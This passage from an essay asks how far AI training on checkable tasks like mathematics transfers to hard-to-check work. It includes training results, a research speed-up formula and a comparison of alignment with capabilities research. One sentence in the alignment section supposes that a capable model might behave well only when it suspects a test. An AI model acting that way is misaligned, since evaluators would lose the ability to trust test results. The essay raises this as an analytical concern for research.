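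| Rubrics (Gunjal and colleagues) | No such comparison | Up to 31% on HealthBench |
| Multiple-choice rewriting (Zhang and colleagues) | No such comparison | 0.5 to 3.3 points |

Multiple-choice questions can be less effective for training than questions that require a written answer. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained three copies of raw Qwen3-4B on questions about the same advanced topics. One copy had to answer with mathematical expressions such as equations or matrices, one with numbers, and one by choosing among options. The raw model averaged 13.3% across their tests. The copies trained on expressions and numbers reached 31.8% and 31.2%, and the multiple-choice copy reached 25.2%. The multiple-choice copy did worse even on GPQA Diamond, which is itself multiple choice, scoring 29.3% against 43.6% for the copy trained on expressions.

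Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that multiple-choice options let a model work backwards from the answers. When they removed the options from a set of difficult questions, the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B fell from 69.3% to 55.6%. Researchers never get a list that includes the right answer. But working backwards is of little use on Zhang and colleagues' questions, which ask which of two replies is better, so this result isn't direct evidence against Zhang and colleagues' method.

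### Why the spending is weak evidence

Developers would want these rewards even if transfer from mathematics were good. If training on mathematics gave a model 70% of the possible gain, the other 30% would still be worth pursuing, and customers might notice the difference. Part of that 30% is taste, such as choosing the tone of a reply or how much detail to include. Contest problems can't teach a model what its users like, so a model that reasons well may still lack taste.

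Judges also help with mathematics. In 168 cases where a standard rule-based checker and OpenAI's model o3 disagreed about whether a complicated answer was correct, human graders agreed with o3 about 94% of the time. A developer might therefore use a judge because its mathematics checker is unreliable. A study covered in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) also found that mixing the two kinds of reward can work better than using either alone.

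Suppose developers would be 80% likely to buy such rewards if transfer were strong and 95% likely if it were weak. Someone who thought weak transfer was 50% likely should then raise that to only about 54% on learning that developers buy them. These probabilities are invented, but any plausible pair gives a similarly small shift, because companies have good reasons to buy in both cases.

Companies would have little reason to keep hiring lawyers to write legal tasks if training on mathematics gave a model as much legal skill at a tenth of the cost. Their spending on these tasks is therefore evidence against that extreme version of the optimistic view. Data on how much companies spend on each kind of task, and how that changes as they train more on mathematics, would be much better evidence, but companies keep it secret.

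### How much the hard part slows the whole

Even a little transfer could matter a great deal for the speed of research. Suppose a fraction c of researchers' time goes to checkable work, AI makes that work s times faster, and AI makes the rest h times faster. Then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{c}{s} + \dfrac{1-c}{h}}$$

Suppose a team spends 60% of its time on checkable work, and AI makes that work ten times faster. With no transfer to the rest of the work, a project that used to take 100 days takes 6 + 40 = 46 days, which is 2.2 times faster. If partial transfer makes the rest 1.5 times faster, the project takes about 33 days, which is 3.1 times faster. With full transfer, all the work goes ten times faster and the project takes 10 days.

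Without transfer, further progress on the checkable part soon adds little. Even if that part took no time, the overall speed-up would be only 2.5 times. Work without a check takes up 87% of the 46-day project, so most of the remaining gain would have to come from speeding up that work.

The sceptic's guess of less than 10% is therefore less pessimistic than it sounds. A tenfold speed-up is a gain of 900%. If a tenth of that gain, or 90%, carried over to the hard-to-check work, that work would be 1.9 times as fast and the whole project 3.7 times as fast.

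The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mixture of work. If experiments become faster, they might instead test all eight of their ideas rather than judge which two to test. They would spend less time choosing, though they would still have to interpret eight sets of results. But AI could also produce more results than people can properly review, which would increase the share of work that is hard to check.

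### If alignment research is harder to check

Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems do what their developers intend, while capabilities research tries to make them more powerful. Benchmarks can often measure the results of capabilities research. Many people think a larger share of alignment research has no reliable check, because its methods must also work on future systems and in situations too dangerous to stage. A capable model might also behave well only when it suspects a test, and a test meant to work against an opponent has to cover whatever the opponent might try.

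Suppose 60% of capabilities research is checkable, as in the earlier example, but only 30% of alignment research is.

| Speed-up of the hard-to-check work | Capabilities research | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.5 times | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |

Without transfer, AI would raise the pace of capabilities research relative to alignment research by a factor of about 1.6. With modest transfer the factor would still be 1.5, and only near-complete transfer would remove the gap. A company could compensate by moving people and computing into alignment, or by slowing its capabilities work. Without transfer, it would need roughly 60% more alignment researchers to keep the relative pace unchanged, assuming each new one contributes as much as the others.

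Not everyone accepts the premise. In 2022 OpenAI's alignment team, then led by Jan Leike, argued that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it. If so, more of the field may be checkable than it appears, at least by people. The agents' successes in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiment and in Anthropic's study of weak supervision also count against the premise.

But people had already turned those problems into scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied failures that their title calls "well-characterized", and a failure that nobody has thought of has no test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warned about errors that neither people nor AI reviewers would notice, and a higher score on an existing test can't rule those out.

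More of capabilities research may also be hard to check than the premise implies. An idea that works on a small model can fail on a large one, and a company can afford only a few very large training runs. People at OpenAI still decide which ideas to try in those runs. If similar shares of alignment and capabilities research are hard to check, weak transfer would slow both about equally, and alignment research would not fall behind for this reason.
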